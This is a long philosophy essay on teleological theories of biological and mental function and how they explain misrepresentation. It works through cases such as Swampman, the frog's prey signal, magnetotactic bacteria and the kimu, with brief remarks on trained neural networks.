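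The heart's sound is a harder case for Piccinini than for Neander. Doctors listen to it to detect disease, so it regularly helps people survive. Similarly, a nose that holds up a driver's glasses may prevent a crash. Piccinini could deny that these contributions are stable enough to count, or could accept that some hearts have acquired a second function. Neither answer is absurd, but the line between a function and an accidental benefit is less clear than on the historical theory.

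On Bence Nanay's modal theory, a part's function is, roughly, to do whatever would contribute to the organism's fitness if the part did it. The theory easily allows for failure, since a damaged pineal gland still has the function of secreting melatonin if doing so would help the organism. But flying away from a leopard seal would also help a penguin, and its flippers aren't for flying. Nanay therefore needs to limit which possibilities count, much as Fodor needed to rank them.

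Another way to identify a system's goals without referring to its history is to look at how robustly it reaches an outcome. Body temperature returns to about 37 degrees after a run, a cold bath or a night of fever. A system is more strongly directed at an outcome if it can reach it from more starting points and despite more disturbances. An experimenter can measure this by disturbing the system and watching what it does.

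However, robustness alone is a poor guide to purpose. A marble rolls to the bottom of a bowl from anywhere on the rim, but it has no goal. The measure also gives the wrong result for the animal that lives on wasps but whose reversed signal sends it the wrong way nine times in ten. Since the animal most dependably gets away from wasps, by this measure it would be good at avoiding them, and its starvation would be incidental.

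### Robust and stabilised outcomes

Nicholas Shea's theory combines robustness with history. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, it requires a representational system to produce outcomes that are both robust and stabilised. An outcome is robust if the system produces it in response to a range of inputs and external conditions. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes doesn't meet the robustness requirement, but one that also closes them when the light changes barely meets it.

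An outcome is stabilised if its past occurrences help to explain why the system produces it now. This can happen through natural selection, through individual learning, or because the outcome helped the system itself to survive. Shea also allows a designer's intention to take the place of stabilisation.

The marble's outcome is robust but not stabilised, since past usefulness doesn't explain why the marble rolls to the bottom. If the starving animal's ancestors had normal signals, they caught wasps in many positions and conditions, and survived because they did. Catching wasps was therefore both robust and stabilised, so it can be what the signal is for even though this animal usually fails to catch them.

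Shea also requires that parts inside the system carry information about the surroundings or share a structure with them, which affects what each part represents. Some critics think these requirements are still too easy to meet, because many plants and bacteria seem to qualify. Tyler Burge makes this complaint about teleological theories in general, arguing that saying a bacterium represents its surroundings explains nothing about it. Shea's defenders can answer that such simple systems have only very simple representations. But these systems may have states that serve a purpose without representing anything, like the wire in a doorbell.

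### Swampman

Donald Davidson's Swampman is the standard objection to historical theories. Particles collide by chance in a swamp and form a man physically identical to Davidson. Swampman has no ancestors, and nobody designed or copied him. He talks to Davidson's friends, and they notice nothing unusual.

Suppose Swampman sees a coil of rope at dusk and jumps back. Most of us would say he mistook it for a snake. On Neander's definition, however, his visual system isn't for anything, just as his heart isn't for pumping, so he can't have made a mistake.

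Neander replies that we wrongly assume, out of habit, that Swampman's eyes have functions, because every natural thing we meet that is as intricate as an eye has a history of selection. This reply is fairly convincing for his eyes and heart but less so for his mind. If he is conscious, it presumably seems to him that there is a snake on the path, and that looks like a state with content. Some philosophers avoid this conclusion by denying that he is conscious, and others by denying that conscious states must have content.

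Millikan and Neander also compare Swampman's thoughts to water that isn't H₂O. Before chemists knew what water was, people could imagine it having some other composition, but such water was impossible. A Swampman with thoughts might likewise be impossible, even though a Swampman without thoughts is possible.

David Papineau goes further and concedes that Swampman might have thoughts, but he considers this irrelevant because a teleological theory concerns what thoughts are in the actual world. Peter Schulte objects that this concession is incompatible with reducing content to function. The concession also threatens the argument from error. If Swampman could be wrong about the rope without having any purposes, then being wrong doesn't require a purpose, and the argument's fifth premise is false.

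Theories that don't rely on history handle Swampman better. On Nanay's theory, Swampman's visual system immediately has the function of detecting snakes, because detecting them would help him. Piccinini can say that Swampman's heart already contributes to his survival. But the swamp might instead have produced a duplicate of someone whose damaged pineal gland can't secrete melatonin. For Piccinini, such a gland still has the function of secreting melatonin if some glands of its type can. It is unclear whether the duplicate's gland belongs to the same type as human glands, since the duplicate isn't related to any human.

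Shea takes an intermediate position. Landau and Keren (2026) report in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that Shea accepts that Swampman has no settled contents at first, but holds that he can acquire them by learning from feedback. On this view, Swampman's first jump back from a rope wouldn't be a mistake, but a similar jump a month later could be. This gradual change is odd, but the kitten's synapses also acquired their function gradually.

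Swampman is therefore more of a problem for purely historical accounts of function than for teleological accounts as a whole. Someone who is sure that Swampman was wrong about the rope can look for the relevant purpose in what Swampman's brain does for him now.

### A brain area for reading

People have been writing for only about 5,000 years, too short a time for natural selection to have produced a brain area for reading. Yet literate people have one, the visual word form area on the left underside of the brain. Someone who reads "form" as "from" has made an error, apparently in a system that is for recognising words.

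Garson uses this area to argue that evolution can't be the only source of functions in the brain. If synapses that helped a child to recognise words outlasted their rivals, then recognising words is their function. Neuroscientists disagree about how often synapses compete in this way, and some think that the growth of new connections matters more. On Garson's theory, growth without competition wouldn't create a function. But children also learn to read partly by trial and error. A child who says "from" for "form" is likely to hear a correction and drop that response, which is selection among responses even if synapses don't compete. On Millikan's theory, the area could instead get its function from the evolved mechanisms by which children learn.

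The goal-contribution account gives a less certain result. Reading a warning label may save someone's life, but misreading a character's name in a novel doesn't threaten survival, development or reproduction, or stop anyone from helping others. Piccinini could say that recognising words contributes to these goals overall, and that the area therefore has the function of recognising every word, including those in novels. That seems reasonable, though it makes the link between a particular error and a biological goal very indirect.

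### Trained artificial networks

A training algorithm repeatedly adjusts an artificial neural network's connections to reduce the network's errors on some task. John and Steve, in *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, compare this process with natural selection. If training has shaped a pattern of activity to occur when a picture shows a horse, the pattern has that purpose even when a picture of a cow at night sets it off.

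Learning is perhaps a closer comparison for network training. Training usually changes one network step by step, while Garson's theory requires some things to outlast others. Shea's theory fits training more easily, because learning can stabilise an outcome.

A designer's aim can differ from what training rewarded. Steve gives the example of a language model that writes that the earth is flat. Its makers may want true sentences, but if training rewarded only predicting text, the model may have done well by that standard. The sentence is then false by the makers' standard, much as a fuel gauge can be wrong by the driver's standard.

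*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* sets three conditions for a state to represent a property in a task. The state must carry information about the property, the system must use that information, and the state must be able to misrepresent the property. The paper's example is a circuit with a variable that records whether two faces have the same expression. If both faces are smiling and an experimenter sets the variable to "different", the variable has the wrong value.

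In a trained network, this possibility depends on preferring an algorithm that doesn't match the network exactly. The paper suggests that this preference might be justified if a larger system treats the network's exceptional response as an error and tends to correct it. But we would then need to explain why the larger system is right to correct it, which again seems to depend on a purpose.

### Conflicting purposes

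The brain's reward system evolved to direct animals towards things like food and mates. In someone addicted to cocaine, it may also have learned to direct them towards the drug, even if they neglect food and mates as a result. Garson accepts that the system can then have two conflicting functions, one from evolution and one from learning.

Fagerberg (2022) objects that a theory of function shouldn't set contrary standards for the same part. Garson replies that this result is interesting rather than embarrassing, and that the traditional theory also produces it, because natural selection acts at several levels. For example, among water striders, insects that live on the surface of ponds, selection between individuals may favour sexually aggressive males, while selection between groups opposes them.

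Goal contribution doesn't avoid such conflicts either. A honeybee that stings a mammal to defend its colony usually dies, so its sting serves the goal of helping others but undermines the bee's own survival.

Suppose that some activity in the reward system represents a thing as worth pursuing, and that cocaine triggers it. The activity is correct by the standard that learning set but wrong by the evolved standard, because pursuing cocaine gets the person neither food nor a mate. Error is still possible when functions conflict, but a neuroscientist who calls the activity an error should say which function it fails to serve.

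### Parts that have lost a capacity

On Cummins's theory of function, usually called the systemic theory, a part's function is what it contributes to a capacity of a larger system that a researcher wants to explain. The heart's function is to pump if a researcher wants to explain circulation, but it might be to thump if she wants to explain how doctors diagnose heart disease. Millikan agrees that such functions are useful for explaining how a system works. But she points out that clouds have such a function too, producing rain in the rain cycle, and that a cloud can't malfunction. And nothing about a washing machine itself determines whether we should explain how it cleans clothes or how it rattles the dishes.

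A part loses its systemic function, like its causal role, when it loses the relevant capacity. Paul Sheldon Davies accepts something like this, and argues that biology doesn't need a naturalistic notion of malfunction. On this view, a pineal gland that can't secrete melatonin would be different from most others, but not defective. The view needn't rule out every failure, such as a healthy frog snapping at a shadow, but it makes it hard to say that neurons too damaged to distinguish flies from shadows misrepresent anything.

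Garson's main reply is that medicine would make little sense without the idea of malfunction. Doctors want to know how parts of the body fail to do what they are supposed to do, and neuroscientists describe synapses as dysfunctional in Alzheimer's disease. Davies could answer that doctors are interested in harm to their patients, which isn't the same as malfunction. So medical usage gives some support to the idea of malfunction but doesn't settle the matter.

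Other philosophers keep the systemic theory and define abnormal functioning as statistically unusual functioning. But damage can become common. If a pollutant stopped most people's pineal glands from secreting melatonin, this definition would count the damaged glands as working normally.

Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989) argues that theories of function that ignore history can't deal adequately with parts that are unable to perform their functions. On a historical theory, a damaged gland or a stopped heart keeps its function.

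Millikan groups parts by the lineage they were copied from, so a gland that can't do its job still belongs with the glands that can. If a type included only things with the capacity that selection favoured, a broken part wouldn't belong to it and wouldn't have its function. A deaf ear is for hearing, even though it is malformed, because it belongs to a lineage of ears that survived by enabling their owners to hear. There is presumably no exact point at which a malformed ear stops being an ear, but an ordinary deaf ear is clearly still one.

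Piccinini's theory also allows for malfunction, as long as some members of the type can still perform the function. If every living person's pineal gland had stopped working, he would have to count glands from the past. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that his theory permits this, since the relevant population may extend into the past. Even a theory based on present contributions would then rely on history to explain the failure.

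### Standards without obligations

Philosophers often call functions normative. For Millikan, a norm is any measure from which things can actually depart, so even an average counts. Garson means only that a part with a function can fail to perform it. Neither use implies that a heart has a duty to pump, as the word "normative" might suggest.

Such a norm doesn't imply that anything ought to happen. The hooks on a tapeworm's head are for gripping its host's gut. Hooks too weak to hold on have failed, but it doesn't follow that they ought to have held or that anyone should help them. Hume warned against deriving what ought to be from what is, and teleological theories are meant to explain error by facts about nature. Their supporters therefore say that claims about functions, and about the standards of accuracy that depend on them, describe how things are without prescribing anything.

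Some philosophers call a claim "normative" only if it entails an "ought", and in that sense functions aren't normative. This could be just a disagreement about a word. The more serious worry is that something can easily depart from a measure without anything having gone wrong, as a man two metres tall departs from the average height.

Tim Lewens has a similar worry about selection. Currents can sort the pebbles on a beach so that small ones gather at one end, and Lewens thinks that the reasons for saying that naturally selected traits have functions apply equally to sorted pebbles. He concludes that it is a "waste of time" to look for a principled difference between real and apparent functions. If he is right, we are not speaking literally when we say that a neural response has failed.

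Unlike an average, a historical function helps to explain why something exists. Pumping helps to explain why there are hearts at all, whether or not anyone measures hearts against it, and that is a good reason to treat pumping as the heart's own standard. It is less clear that this answers Lewens, because the way currents move small pebbles also explains why those pebbles are at one end of the beach. A defender of historical functions has to show that selection differs from sorting, and Garson's difficulties with rocks suggest that this is harder than it looks.

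If the difference can be shown, a standard without an "ought" seems to be enough for simple neural representations. A map can show a bridge in the wrong place even if nobody is obliged to correct it. A false alarm about a predator is still false even if the animal is better off with a visual system that often produces them. Beliefs are harder to explain, because many people think that someone who learns that her belief is false ought to give it up. A function alone can't provide that "ought", but a defender of teleological accounts could explain it separately, perhaps by what people owe to one another or by the value of knowing the truth.

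## How a function fixes what is represented and what counts as an error

Some marine bacteria need to avoid oxygen. They contain tiny magnets, called magnetosomes, that pull them towards magnetic north and down into sediment where there is little oxygen. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, the bacteria follow it upwards and die.

Dretske discussed these bacteria in *Misrepresentation* (1986), as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. He was looking for "nature's way of making a mistake", and the bacteria seemed to provide an example. By then he held that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. If the magnets' function is to indicate the direction of oxygen-free water, they misrepresent it when the bar magnet is near, because they point up and that water is below.

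But the magnets could equally be for indicating the direction of magnetic north where the bacterium is. The bar magnet changes that direction, so the magnets indicate it correctly, and the bacterium dies only because local magnetic north no longer leads to the sediment. If the magnets are instead for indicating the direction of the Earth's own magnetic north, they indicate it incorrectly, so there is an error again. Evolutionary history seems to support all of these descriptions, because the magnets led earlier bacteria to oxygen-free water by pointing to magnetic north. Dretske concluded that this wasn't a clear case of error.

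It may not matter much if bacteria turn out to represent nothing, but the same question arises for a walker who takes a rope for a snake. Her visual system has made a mistake if its function is to detect snakes, but not if its function is to detect long, coiled things. To say that she is wrong about the rope, we need a rule for deriving a state's content from its function, and the main teleological theories disagree about that rule.

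### Near and distant causes

Someone who sees a chair across the room represents a solid object. If she represented only the light it reflects, or the firing in her retina, she wouldn't try to sit on the chair. Philosophers call the chair a distal cause of her perception, and the light and the retinal firing proximal causes. The problem of distal content is to explain why her perception represents the chair when it depends just as much on the light.

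Having a second way to detect something doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the bacteria could also find the sediment by sensing that the water was getting darker. Their internal state would then correlate with oxygen-free water, but also with the disjunction "magnetic north or less light", and its function might be to indicate the disjunction.

Dretske's answer was to require learning. If an animal can keep learning new signs of the same distal thing, its state has no fixed list of proximal causes to indicate, while the distal thing stays the same. This fits a person who learns to recognise snakes by their tracks as well as their looks. But it implies that inborn perceptual systems have no definite content, so an animal born with a fear of snakes couldn't mistake a rope for a snake. By 1988 Dretske seems to have dropped learning as a general requirement, though he still thought that only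 learning could produce contents that explain behaviour.

### Millikan and what the consumer needs

Millikan's theory starts from the system that uses a representation. When a beaver notices danger, it splashes its tail on the water and nearby beavers dive for cover. The beaver that splashes is the producer of the signal, and the beavers that dive are its consumers. We can find the content of a splash in three steps:

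1. Ask what the consumers' response is for. Diving is for escaping from danger.
2. Look at the past occasions on which diving did this, and so helped to preserve beavers that dive when they hear a splash.
3. Ask what the splash had to correspond to on those occasions for diving to help. There had to be danger at that place and time.

The content of a splash is therefore that there is danger here and now. If a harmless log startled the beaver, the splash is false and the beaver's neighbours waste energy by diving.

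The place and time of a splash are part of the signal. A splash further upstream represents danger further upstream, so one rule, which Millikan calls a mapping rule, covers every splash. Honeybee dances follow a richer mapping rule. When a bee that has found nectar dances, the direction and length of its waggling run correspond to the direction and distance of the nectar. Even a dance that no bee has performed before has content, because the rule covers it.

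Millikan uses "Normal", with a capital N, for the conditions that explain the consumer's past successes. These conditions needn't be usual. A needless dive does a beaver little harm compared with missing a predator, so diving at splashes could be worthwhile even if most of them were false alarms. A beaver that dives at a false alarm might happen to avoid a falling tree, but accidents like that don't explain why beavers dive, so they don't make the conditions Normal.

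In *Teleosemantics*, Papineau (2016) describes monkeys that run into the trees when they hear one alarm call, look up when they hear another and look down when they hear a third. These responses make the calls about leopards, eagles and snakes respectively, because each response helps a monkey survive one of those dangers.

In the frog, the producer is the visual system, which signals when something small, dark and moving appears, and the consumer is the prey-catching system. The prey-catching system's function is to get food, and in the frog's ancestors it did this when there was food where the tongue went. So the signal represents that there is frog food at that location. It doesn't represent light or a retinal image, because neither feeds a frog. The theory therefore gives the signal a distal content without requiring the frog to learn anything.

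By the same reasoning, the bar magnet causes the bacteria to make an error, since following their internal magnets kept earlier bacteria alive only when those magnets pointed to oxygen-free water. The walker is also wrong about the rope if the function of jumping back is to avoid snakes.

One objection to Millikan's theory is that a frog needs oxygen and gravity to benefit from catching a fly, yet the signal surely doesn't represent those. Defenders of Millikan answer that oxygen and gravity are present whether or not the signal occurs, and that its content includes only conditions specific to the signal. Neander raised a more difficult case, in which an infected fly or a nearby crow might kill the frog. When snapping helped the frog's ancestors, the fly was healthy and no crow interfered, so Millikan's theory seems to imply that the signal means "food that isn't infected, with no crow about",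 with the list of conditions continuing indefinitely.

Millikan replies that the frog's visual system could have the function of producing a signal with this content only if something that reached the frog's eyes carried the information that the fly was healthy and the crow absent, and she thinks nothing does. Her reply isn't entirely convincing, because if most flies are healthy, a small, dark, moving thing is good evidence of a healthy fly, just as it is good evidence of food. It also makes the content depend partly on the system that produces the signal, and Neander thinks a theory of perception should begin with that system.

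### Neander and what the producer responds to

On Neander's theory, a perceptual state represents what the system that produces it has the function of responding to. A system responds to something, in this sense, when that thing causes it to do something. If red things cause a visual system to enter a certain state, and natural selection favoured the system partly for responding this way, the state represents that red is present. The state is false when something that isn't red causes it, as can happen when a coloured background makes a grey patch look red.

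A system that responds to a red berry also responds to the light from the berry, so Neander adds a condition to exclude the light. A perceptual state R represents C, and not a proximal cause of R, if:

1. Natural selection favoured the system for producing R in response to C.
2. If natural selection also favoured the system for producing R in response to the proximal cause, this was because responding to the proximal cause was a means of responding to C, and not the other way round.

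The visual system responded to the berry by responding to the light, not the other way round. Like Fodor's asymmetric dependence, this condition relies on one connection depending on another. But it concerns what was a means to what in the visual system's history, so we don't have to compare possible worlds.

Critics have questioned whether the condition about means fits the rest of the theory. Peter Schulte thinks it does, but argues that it gives some states the wrong content, perhaps including states involved in smell. Todd Ganson objects to Neander's reliance on causes. The brain estimates distance partly from visual cues that correlate with distance but aren't caused by it, so it is unclear how the resulting states could represent distance on her account.

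Neander's theory gives the frog's signal a different content from Millikan's. The nutrients in a fly have no effect on a frog's eye, and natural selection can't have favoured a sensitivity that no frog had. The visual system did respond to a certain combination of visible features, so the signal represents something small, dark and moving, and its content doesn't involve infections or crows.

Neander thinks this content is also more useful to scientists. On mainstream theories of vision, the brain represents an object's surface features before anything deeper, such as whether the object is good to eat. On Millikan's theory, the frog might represent food without representing anything as small or dark.

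However, Neander's theory may count too few responses as errors. On this theory, the magnets inside a bacterium can't represent oxygen-free water, because it doesn't act on them. The walker's visual system responds to long, coiled shapes. A snake's appearance and movement affect her eyes, but whatever else makes it a snake does not, just as nutrients don't affect a frog's eyes. Her perception of the rope may therefore be correct. The brain's response to a facelike socket may also be correct, if it represents only a facelike arrangement of parts. Neander could say that the walker's mistake is her belief that there is a snake on the path, but that belief needs a separate theory.

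### Papineau and desires

Papineau's theory explains the content of beliefs by way of desires:

1. A desire represents the effect that it is for producing. A desire for food has the function of getting food, because natural selection or learning favoured desires of this type for having that effect.
2. A belief represents the condition that guarantees that actions based on it will satisfy the desires it acts with. Suppose someone who wants food goes to the fridge. If there is food in the fridge, going there will satisfy her desire, so her belief is that there is food in the fridge.

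If the fridge is empty, her belief is false, and this explains why she went there and is still hungry.

Finding food also depends on her other beliefs, such as where the fridge is. Papineau therefore applies the rule to whole sets of beliefs, and identifies the content of a single belief by comparing the sets that include it. But even if all her beliefs are true, they don't quite guarantee success, because she also relies on gravity and a supply of oxygen, and may have no beliefs about either.

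It is also hard to say which effect a desire is for. A desire for food leads to certain movements, then to eating, then to absorbing nutrients, and perhaps eventually to having more offspring. Papineau answers that a desire represents only its most immediate effect, at the lowest level of analysis that still treats the desire as a single part of the organism. That rules out nutrients and offspring, but critics dispute whether it leaves exactly one effect.

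In *Teleosemantics and Indeterminacy* (1998), Papineau argued that earlier replies to Fodor had missed the importance of beliefs and desires working together, and he doubted that simpler animals' states had definite contents. By 2016 he had a more general theory that also covers animals such as frogs, which may not have beliefs or desires. On this theory, a signal represents the condition that ensures the consumer's behaviour does its specific job. If the specific job of snapping is to get food, the frog's signal represents food.

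### A fly, a pellet and a looming object

To compare the candidate contents, suppose that an edible fly, an air-gun pellet and a large looming object each trigger the frog's signal once. A healthy frog wouldn't normally snap at the looming object, but one with brain damage might.

| What the signal represents | Edible fly | Pellet | Large looming object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frog food | Correct | Error | Error |
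| A fly | Correct | Error | Error |
| A small, dark, moving thing | Correct | Correct | Error |

A frog that represented only small, dark, moving things could still be wrong, as the looming object shows, although some philosophers assumed it never could be. "Frog food" and "a fly" give the same results for these three events, but they would differ over an edible beetle, which is food but not a fly, and over a poisonous fly.

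On Millikan's theory, the frog snaps at the pellet because of a false signal, so its behaviour is misdirected. On Neander's, the signal is true, and the snap is wasted only because this small, dark, moving thing isn't food. Neander's explanation resembles that of the bacterium's death on the view that its magnets track local magnetic north. In both explanations, the organism represents the world correctly, but its surroundings no longer match the conditions that helped its ancestors.

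Millikan returned to the frog example in *Teleosemantics and the Frogs* (2024). In *Living with semantic indeterminacy* (2024), Bergman connects the view that the frog represents an insect with Millikan's 1991 work, and notes that her more recent work takes a different view. The "frog food" row is therefore best read as a result of her earlier theory.

### Properties that go together

Fodor argued that a function can't settle which row is right, for much the same reason Hutto and Myin gave about flies and food. Suppose that, where frogs live, all flies are small, dark, moving things, and vice versa. We can then say the detector is for detecting flies or for detecting small, dark, moving things, but if the content depends on which description we choose, it isn't a fact about the frog.

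The difference between the heart's pumping and its thumping suggests a reply, because only the pumping made a difference to survival. We can likewise ask what would have happened if being edible and being small and dark hadn't occurred together in flies. A frog that caught edible things that were neither small nor dark would have done well, and one that caught only pellets would have starved, so food made the difference to survival. But being small and dark made the difference to the signal, since pellets would have set it off and edible things that were neither small nor dark wouldn't have.

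This leads to another kind of indeterminacy, which remains even if the properties don't always go together. Neander illustrates it with antelopes that have a new form of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. The new form increased their uptake of oxygen, which allowed them to move to higher ground, where richer summer pasture made them healthier and more likely to reproduce. Natural selection favoured the haemoglobin for all of these effects, so all of them seem to be its function. Similarly, the frog's detector responded to small, dark, moving things, which helped the frog to catch and eat them, and so to reproduce. The fly's appearance and its food value are both part of this history, even if many small, dark, moving things were inedible.

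Neander's rule selects the part of the history that the detector responded to, and Millikan's selects the part that the prey-catching system needed. Nicholas Agar combines them, so that the signal represents small, dark, moving food. Manolo Martínez proposes that it represents the natural kind that explains why these properties so often occur together, which would be something like a fly. Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, argues that none of the existing accounts solves the problem and develops a version of teleosemantics based on explanation, which also favours "a fly". "Fly" seems too narrow for real frogs, which eat many kinds of insect, but the signal could represent a broader kind. Philosophers are still proposing alternatives, such as the "causal-behavioral" theory in Withrington's *Frogs recognize prey* (2024).

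The problem also arises for the simple cells in the primary visual cortex that Baker and colleagues discuss, which respond to a brighter patch next to a darker one. Neander's rule probably implies that these cells represent that pattern, or an edge. Millikan's could imply that they represent a boundary between two objects, if later parts of the visual system need a boundary there to do their job. Responding to the edge of a shadow on a smooth wall would then be an error on Millikan's theory but not on Neander's.

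Each rule gives a fairly definite answer, so Fodor was wrong if he thought we could never use a teleological theory to choose between the descriptions. But we can't use evolutionary history to decide between the rules, since they all start from the same history. We need some other reason to prefer one, such as how well it explains behaviour.

### The kimu

Paul Pietroski invented a case that challenges Millikan's rule. The kimu are colour-blind creatures until a mutation gives some of them a mechanism that produces a brain state, B, in response to red. These kimu enjoy being in B, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to see the rising sun. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn, so the climbers avoid them and survive, and the mutation spreads for this reason alone.

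On Neander's theory, B represents red, while on Millikan's it represents that there are no snorf in that direction, because B helped the kimu only when it led them away from snorf. Pietroski finds Millikan's answer hard to believe, because a kimu might never have seen a snorf and might not recognise one right in front of it. If someone planted a red flag among a crowd of snorf, the kimu would eagerly approach it.

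Millikan accepts that B represents fewer snorf in that direction, and replies that what a state represents can differ from what causes it. A tortoise can't see that something is nutritious, yet its perception may mean that there is food this way. Carolyn Price adds that wanting to avoid snorf is a better reason to climb a hill than wanting to see red. But people climb hills to see the sunrise, so wanting to see red could be a good enough reason. A scientist who wants to know how the kimu tell red things from green ones may also not be looking for their reasons.

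The flag seems to favour Neander's account of B. A kimu that walks up to it finds the red it was looking for, and it is odd to say that the kimu was wrong about animals it couldn't recognise. Something has still gone wrong, because the mechanism spread because it kept kimu away from snorf, and it has now led this kimu to them. But a false representation isn't needed to explain the failure, since behaviour can fail to do what it is for even when the animal represents its surroundings correctly.

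We can accept this about the kimu without accepting Neander's view of the frog. The sun and the absence of snorf are separate things that happened to go together, and the kimu never dealt with the snorf. The frog, however, swallows what it sees, and it snaps in order to eat. Food is therefore a more natural content for the frog's signal than the absence of snorf is for B, although the frog can't detect nutrients any better than the kimu can detect snorf.

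### Whether indeterminacy matters

Perhaps we don't have to choose a single content for the frog's signal. Daniel Dennett doesn't see this sort of indeterminacy as a problem, and Bergman argues that the signal might really have several contents. Bergman divides the frog's past successes into eight steps. A speck crosses the frog's field of vision, projects an image on its retina and causes a neural signal. The frog turns its head and shoots out its tongue, the tongue meets the speck, and the frog swallows it. The speck is an insect, which nourishes the frog and helps it to breed.

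On this view, correctness is partly a matter of degree, because a new occasion can resemble these successes more or less closely. If an insect flies past, the occasion can resemble them in every respect. If a pellet flies past, there is a speck but no insect, so the signal is correct in one respect and incorrect in another.

The contents "speck" and "insect" don't contradict each other. If 95 out of 100 signals occur when there is a speck, but only 80 when there is an insect, the signal is better evidence of a speck. "Speck" therefore suits a researcher who studies how the frog's visual system processes information. But snapping makes more sense if there is an insect, so "insect" suits a researcher who studies how frogs manage to feed themselves. This difference in research interests could explain why the experts disagree.

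A difficulty for Bergman is that philosophers usually treat truth as all or nothing. If a signal is correct about the speck and incorrect about the insect, it is unclear whether it is true. Bergman suggests that correctness and truth may be different things, at least for representations that aren't like sentences. The image on the frog's retina is also part of the history, so it seems to be one of the signal's contents, but hardly anyone thinks that frogs represent their own retinas. Bergman leaves open whether to accept this or to look for a theory with less indeterminacy. Bergman used to compare the frog's signal to a vague word like "tall", but now thinks this was probably a mistake. It is unclear exactly which heights count as tall, whereas the frog's signal definitely meets the conditions for each of several contents.

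This kind of indeterminacy doesn't affect every error, since the signal is wrong about the looming object on every row of the table. But the rope and the socket are more like the pellet, because the rope looks like a snake and the socket looks like a face. If perceptual content is indeterminate in people too, the walker's perception is correct when read as "long, coiled thing" and incorrect when read as "snake", so we can call it an error only after saying which content we mean. This is a weaker result than defenders of the argument from error might have hoped for, but purpose can still explain why "snake" is among the contents and "length of rope" is not.

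### Quarks, tomorrow and new concepts

Neander's theory covers only perception, but the walker also believes that there is a snake on the path, and people have beliefs about much stranger things. Some critics think that a teleological theory could work for food, shelter and mates but not for things that never made the right kind of difference to survival. Quarks, the particles that make up protons and neutrons, are everywhere, so nobody can have gained an advantage by responding to their presence and not to their absence. Tomorrow hasn't happened yet, so it has never caused a thought about tomorrow, and things that don't exist have never helped or harmed anyone.

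Tomorrow is the easiest of these for a theory based on how people use their beliefs. Suppose someone keeps tomorrow evening free because she wants to hear a concert and believes it is then. She will get what she wants only if she is right about the day. Papineau can therefore say what her belief represents, even though tomorrow's concert didn't cause it.

Other thoughts are too new to have a history of their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of John, who wants to bury his broken iPhone 12 under a magnolia tree. Presumably neither evolution nor learning ever favoured that desire. Papineau could answer that simple beliefs and desires get their contents first and so give contents to the concepts they contain, which people can then combine in new ways. This is plausible, but someone would have to work out the details, including how John's concept of a phone got its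 content.

Millikan's derived functions are meant to account for new concepts. Learning may give a new ability a function, as an octopus's colouring mechanism gives one to a new pattern on its skin. Suppose natural selection favoured a mechanism for learning to recognise individual people by their faces. When a woman learns her new neighbour's face, her ability has the derived function of recognising that neighbour, who played no part in human evolution. If she later greets a stranger as the neighbour, she is wrong by the standard this function sets, even though she may have acquired the ability only a few days before.

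Millikan thinks some mechanisms evolved for learning to recognise animal species. On her view, a concept applies to whatever it has the function of recognising, not to whatever fits its owner's description. A child who thinks whales are fish therefore still has a concept of whales, and her belief about them is false.

This is much harder to apply to quarks, because nobody recognises a quark by looking at it. A physicist's concept of a quark depends on instruments, mathematics and words learned from other people. Millikan holds that words have functions too, because people keep using them when they help to convey information and coordinate behaviour. So a chain of derived functions may lead from evolved ways of learning to the concept of a quark. But even if the concept has a purpose, we still need to explain why that purpose concerns quarks and not the readings on the physicist's instruments,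 which is the problem of distal content again. No other naturalistic theory has clearly explained how people think about quarks, or even about carburettors.

Martínez points out that familiar concepts can cause trouble when people apply them far away. For example, nobody could have got a meal by acting on the belief that there was food in the Pinatubo volcano during an eruption. If past successes determine the mapping rule for beliefs about food, many different rules will fit those successes equally well and disagree only about places like the inside of the volcano.

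Saul Kripke's puzzle about addition has the same structure. The operation "quus" gives the same answer as "plus" when both numbers are less than 57, and otherwise gives 5. If someone has only ever added numbers less than 57, her answers fit both operations, so they don't show that she meant "plus", although we want to say that she did. Bergman is optimistic that a teleological theory can exclude such strange rules for beliefs, but leaves the defence for another occasion. Elsewhere in the paper, Bergman allows teleological theories to rely on a distinction between natural and artificial similarities, which philosophers need for other purposes anyway.

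A teleological account can cover not just perception but also beliefs that guide everyday action, such as a belief about what is in the fridge or who is at the door. When such a belief is false, people tend not to get what they want, so past successes and failures can help determine what it represents. Beliefs about quarks or the inside of a volcano could get a purpose from derived functions, but nobody has yet shown that this purpose is specific enough to determine when the beliefs are true.

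## Misrepresentation, malfunction and useful inaccuracy

Misrepresentation and malfunction can occur separately or together. Toribio (2008), in *Normativity*, describes someone who falls down a flight of steps because an optical illusion makes twelve steps look like ten. Nothing is wrong with her eyes or brain, so this is misrepresentation without malfunction. Someone with arthritis might see all twelve steps correctly and fall anyway, which is malfunction without misrepresentation. And someone might fall because a sudden neural accident has given her double vision, in which case a malfunction causes the misrepresentation.

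On a teleological account, a false state has failed to correspond to the world as it was supposed to. This does not mean that something is broken, because a part can fail to do what it is for without being defective. Toribio points out that a sound heart may pump too little blood under extreme pressure. Graham, in *The Function of Perception*, repeats Millikan's example of sperm, which are for fertilising eggs although almost none of them ever do. Haugeland thought that biological accounts had to treat every false state as a sign of a defect, and so left no room for a healthy animal to be mistaken. If we use "malfunction" only for a fault in the part itself, then on a teleological account every misrepresentation is a failure of function, but only some come from a malfunction.

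### Four kinds of failure

Damage is the most obvious source of error. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a frog with a damaged thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, will try to catch all sorts of unsuitable things, including an experimenter's hand and its own limbs. Philosophers disagree about whether the frog's signal represents food or only something small, dark and moving, but on either view the signal presumably misrepresents a hand.

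Undamaged parts can also produce errors in conditions unlike those they evolved in. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, a circle surrounded by large circles looks smaller than a circle of the same size surrounded by small ones. Artiga (2014), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Teleosemantics*, explains that natural selection favoured our way of representing size because it is right most of the time, and that the illusion is a by-product. The vision scientist Stephen Palmer, whom Graham quotes, says that such illusions occur mostly in books about perception, and that even then we see most things correctly. Someone looking at the Ebbinghaus picture sees the shapes and positions of the circles correctly and misjudges only their relative size.

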